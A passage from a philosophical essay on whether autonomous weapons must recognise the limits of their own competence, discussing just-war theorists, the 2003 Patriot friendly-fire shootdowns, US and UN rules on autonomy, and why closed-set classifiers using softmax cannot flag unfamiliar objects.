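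This argument condemns an agent that suspects it lacks the competence to act and fires anyway. But Lazar counts only the probabilities that the killer sincerely and sanely assigns. He imagines that Allie, in central London, hears what any normal person would take for a human cry and sincerely believes it to be a bushbaby, a small African primate with a human-sounding scream. Her mistake is very stupid, and she still violates Bruce's right to life, but she does not show him the extra disrespect. The confident novice never doubts, so his killings also count as among the less disrespectful ones. Disrespect is therefore a poor foundation for a condition aimed mainly at agents like him.

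Security looks more promising. Lazar compares Allie, who believes that the probability is 0.01 when her evidence supports 0.8, with a counterpart who believes the same and is right. He argues that the error-prone Allie need not endanger more people, because she may also err in the other direction and hold back when it was safe to go ahead. This is a fair defence of someone who errs in both directions, but the novice errs only towards firing, because nothing ever strikes him as doubtful. A recogniser whose only classes are weapons is similarly biased.

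Lazar is also undecided about whether an agent's hidden dispositions can make an act worse. If Allie acts on a probability of 0.01 but would have gone ahead at 0.8, he is inclined to say that her recklessness reflects on her character but doesn't make the act worse. If he is right, a correct strike on a lone tank is no worse because the shooter would also have fired at a harvester. That supports the weaker claim about occasions when an agent actually exceeds its competence, and counts against requiring second-order competence for every killing. If dispositions do make an act worse, the security argument favours the thin reading, since Bruce is as safe with an agent that reliably stops as with one that also knows why.

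Another dispute concerns how sure a killer must be. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticises a "Balancing Approach" on which the required certainty simply rises and falls with military and humanitarian considerations. In his later article, he argues that attackers must at least reasonably believe, on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, that the target is military, and that the standard rises from this minimum with the stakes. Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, rejects a fixed threshold like the criminal court's "beyond a reasonable doubt" and thinks it more promising to fit moral constraints into decision theory. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) keeps a threshold but drops Haque's reference to belief, partly because relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. That change matters for machines because it is controversial whether a drone believes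 anything, but the evidence from its sensors can favour one answer over another either way.

In *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of suffering unjust harm, and that social norms about signals of threat help determine which mistakes are reasonable. Someone who points a realistic toy gun at a stranger sends a signal that everybody understands, but the farmer who welded plates to his harvester had no idea that "large, angular and metal" was a signal to anyone. On a view like Bolinger's, an attacker who relies on a signal should be able to tell when the other person could not have known they were giving it.

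Each of these standards needs an input, whether a probability, a body of evidence or a signal, and each protects civilians only as far as that input can be trusted in the case at hand. The standards give different answers to my hunter's or gunner's question, "how sure must I be?", but all of them presuppose an agent whose confidence is reliable. An agent needs second-order competence to recognize when its confidence is unreliable. This is a better argument for the competence condition than any claim about disrespect, and it requires only the thin reading.

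### When the rules run out

Some philosophers would say that it requires too little. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that an autonomous weapon could exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment were codifiable, or reducible to a complete list of principles, and they hold that it is not. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical summary from Philosophical Disquisitions, traces the idea to John McDowell, who thought that even the subtlest code would eventually give answers that seem wrong to anyone who applies it mechanically.

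If McDowell is right, every agent that works from a list of rules will sooner or later meet a case where following them is wrong, so it needs some way to notice. Noticing that a rule has gone morally wrong seems to require the judgment that no list can capture. This ground therefore supports the thick reading. It also fits the case of the tank with the wounded on its deck much better than the case of the harvester. Purves and his co-authors distinguish between empirical mistakes, such as missing a relevant fact, practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and moral mistakes. The harvester case involved an empirical mistake, whereas striking the tank while its crew were lifting villagers aboard was a moral mistake that better cameras would not have prevented.

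Philosophical Disquisitions questions both halves of the argument. Non-codifiability is plausible but far from certain, and a machine may not need a code, since machine learning lets programs extract patterns from sample cases without anyone writing down the principles. Nor does non-codifiability establish the competence condition. Even if nobody can write rules for when killing is right, somebody may be able to write rules for when to stop. "Hold fire if anyone within fifty metres of the target is lying down or being carried" is crude and would spare many lawful targets, but it would have saved the villagers. Rules for stopping can be much simpler than rules for killing, provided that armies can accept rules cautious enough to forbid many permissible attacks. Sometimes they cannot, as when holding fire means that a column of tanks reaches a town.

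A second argument for the thick reading starts with the rights of enemy soldiers. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins model soldiers as giving up their right not to be targeted by one another. They hold that a person can give up such a right only to a being that can bear duties. A duty-bearer must understand the rights at stake, be able to judge when to hold back, and hold back for moral reasons. A comatose person violates nobody's rights, and a small boy may refrain from hitting his brother only because he fears punishment, but neither shows moral maturity. The paper argues that because a machine cannot grasp the value of human life, soldiers have not given up their right not to be targeted by it, and a commander cannot pass his own permission to kill on to it. It compares the commander to an accountant who may read a client's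 papers but may not send them to another firm.

This argument is the clearest case for the thick reading, and it would require a rich kind of second-order competence for every killing, including the attack on the lone tank in the desert. But it proves a different claim from premise 1. A drone that stopped flawlessly at the edge of its competence would still wrong the tank's crew if it lacked an appreciation of life, so its moral standing disqualifies it. The argument also adds little in the case of the farmer, who never gave any human or machine permission to target him. And it rests on the disputed view that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal rights to kill. Skerker and his colleagues say they mean to explain a widespread aversion to killing by robots, not to convert those who reject that view.

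### Two shooters with the same record

Suppose Vera and Karl have each fired at 200 vehicles, all of familiar types on open ground, and each was right 198 times. Their commander has no other information about them. An armoured harvester then appears. Vera has never seen anything like it and holds her fire, but Karl takes it for a tank and fires.

Karl has done something that Vera has not, and no one could have predicted it from the record. The day before, when both of them destroyed an ordinary tank, is harder to judge. Karl's shot was as accurate as Vera's, his evidence was as good, and his target was as lawful. It is hard to identify anyone whom Karl wronged that day and Vera did not. If each shot is judged separately, the two cases support only the weaker claim.

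The comparison changes once someone has to decide where to send Vera and Karl. Assume that both are right about 99% of familiar vehicles, that Vera stops at every unfamiliar object, and that Karl wrongly fires at every one. The table shows what happens as unfamiliar objects become more common.

| Unfamiliar objects per 100 | Vera's shots | Vera's mistakes | Karl's shots | Karl's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
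| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 95 | about 1 | 100 | about 6 |
| 20 | 80 | about 1 | 100 | about 21 |

The commander has no reason to prefer Vera in a desert where nothing unfamiliar ever appears. On farmland, he would be reckless to send Karl if he knew the difference between them, and careless if he could easily have tested for it but didn't. So premise 1 is most defensible as the claim that an agent may take up a lethal task in a particular place only if it can hold back in the unfamiliar cases that could easily arise there. This applies Gaius's rule about mules to weapons, and it leaves open whether that agent is the weapon, the commander or both together. Critics who also want to condemn the strike in the desert need a different premise, such as the one Skerker and his colleagues supply.

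The pair also favours the thin reading. If good training simply makes Vera's hand freeze at odd shapes, the farmer is as safe as he would be if she could explain the limits of her expertise in detail.

### Whether only the risk matters

Someone might reply that Karl makes more mistakes than Vera, as the table shows, and that this explains the whole difference between them, leaving nothing for a special condition about knowing one's limits to explain. Simpson and Müller develop a position of this kind. They begin with a bridge, which engineers must build to a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that morality requires once one has weighed the costs. If rains that come once in 300 years wash away a well-built bridge, nobody is at fault for the deaths. Similarly, they argue, nobody need be to blame if an autonomous weapon attacks, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants.

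On one view, autonomous weapons may be deployed only if a force that includes them poses a lower risk of unjust death to the enemy's non-combatants than an all-human force would, and only if that risk is as low as technology can feasibly make it. Similarly, people who live below a new dam face the danger that it will burst, but they are better off if floods were more likely to drown them before it was built. By this standard, a weapon that doesn't recognize its own limits may be permissible if it is good enough at everything else.

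This position preserves much of the competence condition. Simpson and Müller's second condition already obliges engineers to make a drone hold back from unlisted objects if doing so is feasible and lowers r₂. Simpson and Müller also hold commanders responsible for using a weapon only within the conditions set for it, so somebody has to notice when those conditions no longer hold. A lorry driver can easily check a bridge's five-ton limit because it is on a sign, but there is no such sign when farmers return to a field.

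The table also shows why r₂ is hard to know for an agent like Karl. His rate of mistakes runs from 1% to 21% depending on how many unfamiliar objects he meets, and his record on familiar objects cannot show where in that range it will fall. Vera's rate stays near 1% of her shots however many unfamiliar objects she meets. Her second-order competence both lowers the risk and makes it possible to estimate before anyone dies.

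Who bears the risk also matters. Simpson and Müller accept James Lenman's principle that whoever imposes a risk must aim the precautions at the safety of each affected person and be able to justify the risk to each. Lenman imagines 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 will probably die. One policy halves everybody's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves 11 by almost eliminating the risk for 19 million people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Lenman finds the second policy objectionable, although it saves more lives. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons are different because they would lower the risk for the enemy's non-combatants, even if the attackers' own soldiers gain more.

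That reply assumes that everyone benefits, which is doubtful if the weapon is oblivious, because its mistakes fall mainly on people who live and work among things its designers left off the list. Suppose a region has a million civilians, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk of being killed by an all-human army, so that 100 are expected to die. Using drones cuts the risk to 1 in 33,000 for 990,000 of them but raises it to 1 in 500 for 10,000 farmers with armoured machinery. Expected deaths fall to 50, but 20 of those are farmers, and each farmer is twenty times as likely to die as before. Under the principle Simpson and Müller accept, the army cannot justify this to the farmers by pointing to the lower total. The example is uncomfortably close to one of their own, in which a robot patrol in eastern Ukraine would tell armoured vehicles from soft-skinned ones by their heat and shape.

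The objection does succeed against an absolute version of premise 1. If a weapon with poor second-order competence lowered the risk for every group of civilians, farmers included, and nobody could feasibly improve it, a ban would put all of them in more danger and would be hard to justify to any of them. Critics who would still forbid the weapon need a reason other than the safety of those it might kill by mistake, and Skerker and colleagues offer the most developed candidate.

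### Limits that nobody could know

No finite agent can recognise every situation it fails to understand. A competent officer may accept a surrender that is a trick, or overlook a family hiding silently in a hut. If premise 1 required her to detect all such cases, it would rule out all killing in war. Some pacifists would welcome that conclusion, but the argument would no longer be an objection to autonomous weapons in particular.

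The premise therefore has to require adequate second-order competence, and Gaius's phrase "knows, or ought to know" provides a standard for it. What an attacker ought to notice depends on the stakes, the likelihood of a mistake and the ease of checking, as do the dangers she may leave unchecked. She has no duty to notice the silent family if she has searched as carefully as the danger allowed, but she ought to anticipate returning farmers, since anyone who plans a patrol over farmland can foresee them.

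This repair makes the critics' argument harder to establish. If adequacy comes in degrees, premise 3 can't just be that a classifier sometimes fails to recognise its limits, because people sometimes fail too. The critics must show that the classifier falls below the standard for the place where the army wants to use it. Part of the philosophical argument then becomes a question about error rates, and the answer could differ between a minefield at sea and a village road.

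### Checks on the checks

The last objection is that the condition leads to an infinite regress of checks. If Vera may fire only if she can judge whether her skill at recognising tanks covers this case, it seems that she must also be able to judge whether that judgement is any good, then whether her judgement of that judgement is any good, and so on.

The regress starts only if one confuses having a competence with having verified it. Premise 1 requires Vera's sense of her limits to be reliable, but she need not prove that it is, just as a bridge can be safe even if the people crossing it haven't read the engineer's report. On the thin reading, no regress arises because reliably holding back involves no further judgement. The thick reading requires Vera to grasp that she does not understand what she sees, but this doesn't start a regress either, because one can understand that a shape is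 unfamiliar without having a theory of how one noticed.

The objection has more force against the people who arm her. They need evidence that she holds back when she should, and a reason to trust the test that produced it. In practice, further checks bring diminishing returns, and these people may stop when another check would take more resources than its likely benefit justifies. Suppose one check catches 90 of 100 unfamiliar objects. A second, equally good check whose failures are unrelated to the first's should catch 9 of the remaining 10. If both checks miss the same kinds of object, the second may catch none. In *Wilsher*, for example, the senior doctor overlooked the misplaced catheter, and when he replaced it some hours later, he put the new one into a vein as well.

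## Who has to know: the machine, the commander or the whole system

According to premise 2 of the competence objection, the machine makes the decision in an autonomous weapon. Many ordinary weapons seem to be a problem for the argument here. A bullet cannot detect that a child has run in front of it, yet people sometimes use bullets permissibly. If the weapon itself had to recognise the limits of its competence, the competence condition would forbid almost every weapon. Defenders of autonomous weapons infer that the condition applies to the user, and that a drone with a target recogniser is just another tool.

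### Choosing a target and choosing a description

Critics can reply that a bullet makes no choice, because the rifleman has already picked out one man he can see. But people have long used weapons that leave part of the choice of target open. Someone who lays a mine decides only that it will blow up whatever presses on it. Someone who fires an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radio emissions, usually decides that it will hit the strongest source within its field of view. In both cases a person authorises an attack on anything that fits a description, and later events determine what fits.

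The farmland drone works in the same way, except that its user can easily get the description wrong. Its commander has released a weapon that attacks anything to which the recogniser assigns a share of at least 0.8 for one of three classes, though she may believe that she has authorised attacks on tanks. An armoured harvester fits the weapon's description. She needs to know whether the things that could easily fit it, in that place and during that time, are permissible targets.

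Mines show how hard this can be. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because a mine cannot distinguish a soldier's foot from a child's. At sea, the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. A switch triggered by a snapped cable involves no understanding, but it does roughly what the thin reading requires, since it makes the mine harmless once the mine leaves the setting its users chose. So the tool objection is right that a weapon can be permissible without understanding its limits. But the law on sea mines suggests that when users cannot keep control of a weapon, they may have to design it to become harmless on its own.

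### Blame without competence

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman places the burden of knowing a weapon's limits on commanders. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. Schieman replies that a weapon acts only because people have delegated a task to it, and that those people ought to recognise what it cannot do. His main example is Captor, an American sea mine of the late 1970s that released a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Whatever the mine's error rate, the navy had to place it where the risk to civilian ships was small enough to be justified by the military aim. People also had to judge whether there was reason to attack Soviet submarines at all, since this could not be determined from the sound of a propeller.

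On this view, commanders are responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who murdered an Iraqi family after telling a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. He suggests that Green's superiors would have been negligent in keeping him on duty even if he had killed nobody. That supports the demanding form of premise 1, that it is wrong to give an incompetent agent a lethal task whether or not harm follows.

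Still, Schieman's question of who takes the blame is different from the critics' question of whether anyone was competent. A commander can be to blame for a strike precisely because she did not know what the weapon would do, and in that case nobody met the competence condition. Schieman partly concedes this when he predicts that new weapons will increase the burdens of foresight and competence, especially weapons that seem more sensible than they are. He compares these weapons to teenagers, who get some adult permissions before others, and recommends permitting a machine to do less than it is able to do.

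The US Navy already does this with Aegis, its air-defence system for ships. Aegis can carry out a defensive engagement by itself, but crews generally reserve that mode for the last moments before a missile would hit. A human could not react in time by then, and an incoming missile flies very differently from a passing airliner.

### Dividing the work

No single person or machine needs to have all the necessary knowledge. MacIntosh (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that societies divide moral labour among those competent at each part. Legislators make laws, police arrest suspects and judges decide guilt, and an expert at gathering evidence need not know how to select a jury. Only the system as a whole has to reach just verdicts, and people accept that it will sometimes fail. By the same reasoning, a drone could specialise in telling tanks from armoured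 carriers while staff officers find out where the farmers are.

MacIntosh also thinks the skills humans share with animals, such as identifying things in their surroundings, are the hardest to automate, harder than applying legal rules to a situation someone has already described. Machine vision has improved greatly since he wrote, but his concession still makes this division of work less attractive, because the drone does the perceptual part and everyone else relies on it.

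A division of labour also needs a way for doubts to reach someone who can act on them. Suppose an intelligence officer has read that farmers are welding plates to their harvesters, and the engineer who trained the recogniser knows that it has only three classes, but neither knows what the other knows. The commander knows neither fact and cannot recall the drone. The farmer is killed even though the officer and the engineer together had enough information to prevent it.

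Courts can catch such failures, since a judge can exclude bad evidence and an appeal court can free a prisoner years later, but nobody can appeal against a strike. A system therefore has second-order competence only if someone or something that recognises a limit can stop the attack in time. Carter's basketball player, who judged his fitness correctly and then flipped a coin, had the same defect on a smaller scale.

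### Reliable for one task, user and place

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in *Ethik und Militär*, argues that a weapon's reliability can be stated only for a specified task, user and setting. Even a rifle jams at different rates in a laboratory, a temperate forest, a swamp and a sandy desert. A marine who is careful to keep sand out of the breech may do better in the desert than an untrained person does in the laboratory. The reliability of an autonomous weapon also depends on the skill of a larger team, including the people who repair it, load it and counter enemy jamming.

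Anti-radiation missiles are the article's best example. They generally cannot distinguish military emitters from civilian ones. If someone fires one where both are present and it destroys a civilian transmitter, the missile has worked as its designers intended, and the user was negligent to fire it there. A weapon without second-order competence can thus be predictable, and a user who can predict its behavior can supply the competence it lacks.

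It is less clear how far this carries over to a trained recogniser. A user can remember the rule "go for the strongest signal" and apply it to a map. Nobody has written down the rule a recogniser uses to tell tanks from other things, and engineers find out what it will label as a tank mostly by trying it on examples. The article's reply is that dogs and human soldiers are also opaque and can still be highly reliable. That is true, but handlers trust a dog in the kinds of situation where they have watched it work, and testers may never have watched the drone encounter anything like a harvester fitted with steel plates.

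### Confining the weapon to a known setting

Defenders of the tool view can respond that the commander could restrict the weapon to a place, a period and types of target for which testers have established its competence. The weapon would then not need to recognise unfamiliar situations, because these restrictions would make them very rare.

Some opponents of removing humans from lethal decisions accept autonomous weapons in certain settings. Ramos gave a mistaken order in Afghanistan in 2009 that left two fellow Rangers wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he argues that machines cannot replace human judgement in close combat on the ground, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, in the open ocean and in structured airspace. The sky contains much less that could confuse a sensor than a street in a war zone, which is full of rubble, wrecks and people whose intentions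 are hard to read.

*Reliability Standards* proposes a case on land in which a weapon clears an enemy trench within tight limits of time and area. Gunners may shell a purely military trench without making new judgements between shells, so arguably an army may send in drones on the same terms. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a drone, unlike a shell, can pick out a man who has dropped his rifle. It works its way along the trench attacking men one by one at close range, and some of them may by then be wounded or trying to surrender. Even if tight limits keep civilians out of the area, soldiers inside it can still become unlawful targets.

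Confinement moves the competence condition from the weapon to the commander, who has a good deal to find out before launch:

- what the weapon attacks in practice, including the things it mistakes for its targets;
- which of those things are in the area, or could easily enter it while the weapon is active;
- whether an attack on each real target there would be lawful for the whole of that time;
- whether the weapon will stay within its limits if its navigation fails or the enemy jams it.

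In 2018, diplomats in the UN expert group recorded that an operator would have to know a weapon's characteristics and be sure that they suit the environment, according to *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021). A later chapter, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), proposes a way to meet this requirement. Commanders would first work with the weapon in trials, exercises and simulations. The simulations would slow down very fast systems and speed up very slow ones so that people could follow what the weapon does. Commanders would then draw up "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients specify what treatment they want if they become unable to decide.

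In the medical analogy, a doctor at the bedside can notice that the illness is not the one the patient had in mind when she signed. Nobody can make that check for a drone that has lost contact, and the people who signed are not the ones whose lives are at risk.

Short missions reduce the problem considerably. Suppose objects the drone would wrongly attack enter its area at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is 1 − exp(−rt). The table compares a quiet week, when one such object enters every 50 hours on average, with harvest time, when one enters every 2 hours.

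| Time the drone is active | Quiet week | Harvest time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.3% | 8% |
| 2 hours | 4% | 63% |
| 24 hours | 38% | almost 100% |

A commander who has had the fields watched through a quiet week knows r fairly well. She might be able to justify a ten-minute patrol against an important target, but not a 24-hour one, even if r stayed the same.

### When the setting changes after launch

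Suppose the commander launches the drone for two hours in the quiet week. Twenty minutes later the two sides announce a local truce, and the farmers hurry out to bring in the crop. The chance that the drone will meet at least one harvester in the remaining 100 minutes is now about 57% instead of 3%. A strike on a real tank would now be wrong too. Yet everything she believed at launch was true and well supported. Weather can have a similar effect. *Reliability Standards* points out that a sandstorm can make a highly reliable system highly unreliable within an hour.

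Armies have always accepted some risk that circumstances will change between launch and impact. Devitt observes in the earlier chapter that people have mostly regarded the resulting deaths as terrible but not immoral, because the shooters did their best with what they knew. An expert archer senses the wind and waits for a lull, and we do not blame her for a gust that rises while the arrow is in the air. This excuse holds for the few seconds of an arrow's flight, but it weakens as the interval grows. A change that is very unlikely within seconds may be likely within hours, and whoever launches a weapon that will operate for hours has chosen to run that risk.

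A commander who can still observe the area and recall the drone can respond to the truce. The drones that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so their operators could not act on anything they learned after launch. Without contact, only the weapon can respond, though its response may be simple. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its own camera may not be enough to justify a strike, and it may have to withdraw. The lost signal can itself trigger the withdrawal, just as a snapped cable disarms a mine. But no signal is lost when farmers return to a field, so the drone would have to detect that the scene no longer matches what its commander assumed.

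Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. On a short mission in a stable setting, the people who launch the weapon can have the knowledge that the competence condition requires. But if the setting could easily change and nobody can stop the weapon in time, only the machine could detect the change. If the machine lacks second-order competence, so does the whole system after launch, and a commander who knows this should not launch the weapon. Restricted to such cases, the premise still covers many of the uses that make autonomous weapons attractive, such as long patrols under heavy jamming.

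### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Everyone may fail to recognize the limits of a weapon's competence even when it stays in contact with its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. This happened in the air, where Ramos expects sensing to be easier.

On the night of 22 to 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard, Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's descent met the criteria for that class, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq.

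The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. No reply came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

They had seen the computer's conclusion and little that could have contradicted it. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats and included little on how to spot false alarms. The board thought that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if it had been a missile, a delay could have killed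 them.

On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people involved were wrong about what was in the air and about what their own weapon would do.

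Patriot had a category for aircraft, so neither aircraft was an unlisted object, and it sorted radar tracks by programmed criteria, not with a trained classifier. The cases suggest that a human crew does not automatically supply the second-order competence that a machine lacks. A crew needs independent evidence, time to use it, and a correct idea of what its own commands will do.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also pointed out that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. In the 30 days of major fighting, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units. There were millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.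 Its figures also qualify Ramos's list of easier settings, because the sky over Iraq, though perhaps uncluttered for a radar, was a hard place to tell friend from foe.

### The American directive and the United Nations text

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, reissued in January 2023, contains a rule that comes close to the competence condition. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before it continues.

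This would stop a drone that strayed from its sector or exceeded its time limit. It would not have saved the farmer, because the drone struck his harvester inside its sector and within its time limit. A commander could add "no farm machinery" to the constraints, but the drone would then have to recognise farm machinery. The directive also requires realistic testing, which might reveal the problem if the testers thought to include harvesters. The directive exempts mines and unguided munitions.

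The directive's best-known requirement is that designs allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor its predecessor made clear what level is appropriate or who determines it. The Patriot crew exercised some judgement over the Tornado, but it is hard to tell from the phrase whether a minute looking at one symbol on a screen would be enough.

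In 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the department 90 days to update the directive. In June, Small Wars Journal (2026) summarised the purpose as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That requirement differs from recognising one's limits, since the drone that struck the harvester did not violate any order. US Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline allowed enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

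A Senate panel has approved more specific rules, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or terminate its operation, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. Rules like these would help a commander who learns of the truce in time, if her link to the drone still works.

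The United Nations texts deal more directly with confinement. In 2023 the expert group concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. The group's rolling text of May 2025 puts these limits into a draft instrument, along with mechanisms for a weapon to destroy or deactivate itself. In the earlier calculation, such limits reduce t, and a smaller area also reduces r, but the commander still has to find out what r is.

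In September 2025, 42 states called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 supported the group's work as such a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Løvold considers the report that the group adopted in September 2026 heavily watered down. November's agreement was also diluted. By his account, the draft still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning on the last night of the conference, but those words were gone by half past three. The mandate that states adopted leaves open whether the future instrument will limit where, or for how long, an autonomous weapon may operate.

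## Why a classifier with a fixed list of answers cannot tell that something is new

Premise 3 of the competence objection is that a closed-world classifier cannot detect when a situation is outside its competence. Several results in computer science support versions of this claim, some much stronger than others.

### From missing records to missing classes

The phrase "closed world" comes from work on databases. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the example of an airline database with no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse. Anyone who checks it will conclude that the flight does not connect them. This reasoning relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that cannot be derived from the records as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement would be unknown.

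Airlines have a good reason to prefer the closed version, because the routes a flight does not serve vastly outnumber the ones it does, and recording them all would be impractical. But Reiter pointed out that this shortcut assumes complete knowledge of the subject. His *On Reasoning by Default* has the epigraph "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know". For example, a clerk who doesn't know whether a flight stops in Toulouse cannot leave the entry out, because users will read the gap as a "no".

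The designers of a classifier assume that every object belongs to some class on the list, which is slightly different from the closed-world assumption. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, distinguished the closed-world assumption from domain closure, the assumption that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. The classifier's assumption is a version of domain closure that applies to classes instead of individuals.

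Suppose someone queries a database that has no record of the armoured harvester, asking whether it is a tank, an armoured carrier or a rocket launcher. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is "no" all three times, which is correct. Now add the rule that every object is one of the three. Reiter showed in 1977 that such a database is inconsistent, because the rule requires one of the answers to be "yes" while the assumption makes each of them "no". An engineer who found the contradiction would at least know that something was wrong. The drone's recogniser works under the same rule, but it never produces a contradiction because it simply picks the class with the highest score.

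Researchers in computer vision usually call a recognition problem closed-set if every class is known at training time, and open-set if unknown classes can also appear. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues observed in *Toward Open Set Recognition* that almost everyone had tested recognisers only on closed sets, although unknown classes can appear in real use. In 2022 Safaei, VS and colleagues wrote in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that existing military target recognisers still assumed the same classes in training and testing. The team knew of no earlier attempt to build one without that assumption.

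### Shares that must add up to one

Softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's raw scores into shares, divides a total of 1 among the listed classes, even when the camera is pointing at something that belongs to none of them. With three classes, the largest share is therefore always at least a third.

Suppose the drone flies over a beet harvester, another farm machine that its designers left off the list, and the raw scores are 6 for "tank", 2 for "armoured carrier" and 1 for "rocket launcher". The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, so the share for "tank" is

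403.4 / (403.4 + 7.4 + 2.7) ≈ 0.976.

That is well above the drone's threshold of 0.8. The table shows what happens to the shares if the raw scores change.

| Raw scores | "Tank" | "Armoured carrier" | "Rocket launcher" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 12, 4, 2 (doubled) | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
| −1, −5, −6 (7 less each) | 0.976 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

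Doubling the raw scores removes nearly all the remaining doubt, although "tank" still scores three times as high as "armoured carrier". Subtracting 7 from each score changes nothing, because the shares depend only on the differences between the scores. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) illustrates this with four classes. Raw scores of 0, 5, 0 and 0 give the second class a share of about 0.98 (the paper prints 0.88), and so do scores of −5, 0, −5 and −5, even though the evidence for that class is far weaker with the lower scores. If a network gave the beet harvester low raw scores for all three classes, that would be a useful hint that none of them fits, but softmax would erase it.

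Even the equal split in the bottom row is ambiguous, because it could come from a blurred picture of one of the three weapons or from a sharp picture of a haystack.

The shares also measure something narrower than a commander is likely to suppose. *SmoothOperator* (2026) writes a closed-set classifier's output as the probability of each class given that the input belongs to one of the known classes. At best, then, 0.976 is the probability that the machine is a tank given that it is a tank, an armoured carrier or a rocket launcher. The probability that it is a tank at all is 0.976 multiplied by the probability that it is any of the three. On farmland where only one in ten objects that look like this is a listed weapon, the result is about 0.098. If a mistaken strike would do nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the required probability is 0.9. The softmax output exceeds that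 threshold even though the probability that the machine is a tank, which is what the commander needs, is far below it.

### Labels that reach out for ever

A classifier learns where one listed class gives way to another. Nothing in that task requires it to learn where a class ends.

Suppose an artificially simple recogniser measures only length, and that its training images showed armoured carriers of about 5 metres and tanks of between 6.5 and 7.5 metres. It puts the boundary at 6 metres, and for every metre beyond that, the raw score for "tank" rises by 4 relative to the raw score for "armoured carrier". A 7-metre tank gets a share of 0.98 for "tank". A 10-metre harvester gets 0.9999999, more than any tank in the training images, and a 30-metre barn gets an even higher share.

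Scheirer and his co-authors called the part of the input space that lies far from all training examples "open space". They measured the danger of a label by the share of its total volume that is open space, and proposed that designers keep both this share and errors on known examples low. The length recogniser does about as badly as possible on this measure, because it applies "tank" to everything longer than 6 metres and almost all of that range is open space. A recogniser that used the label only between 6 and 8 metres would not call the barn or the 10-metre harvester a tank, but it would still mislabel a 7-metre harvester.

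The diagnosis has held up better than the early remedies. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) replaced softmax with a layer that also estimates the probability of an unknown class, and proved that it keeps the open-space risk within bounds. But a bounded region for "tank" can still be wide enough to include harvesters. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), including Boult and Scheirer, judged that this method and a related one had done little better in experiments than a good ordinary classifier. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) likewise finds that early methods built on open-space risk often perform poorly on inputs with very many dimensions, such as images.

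### The proof about confidence far from the data

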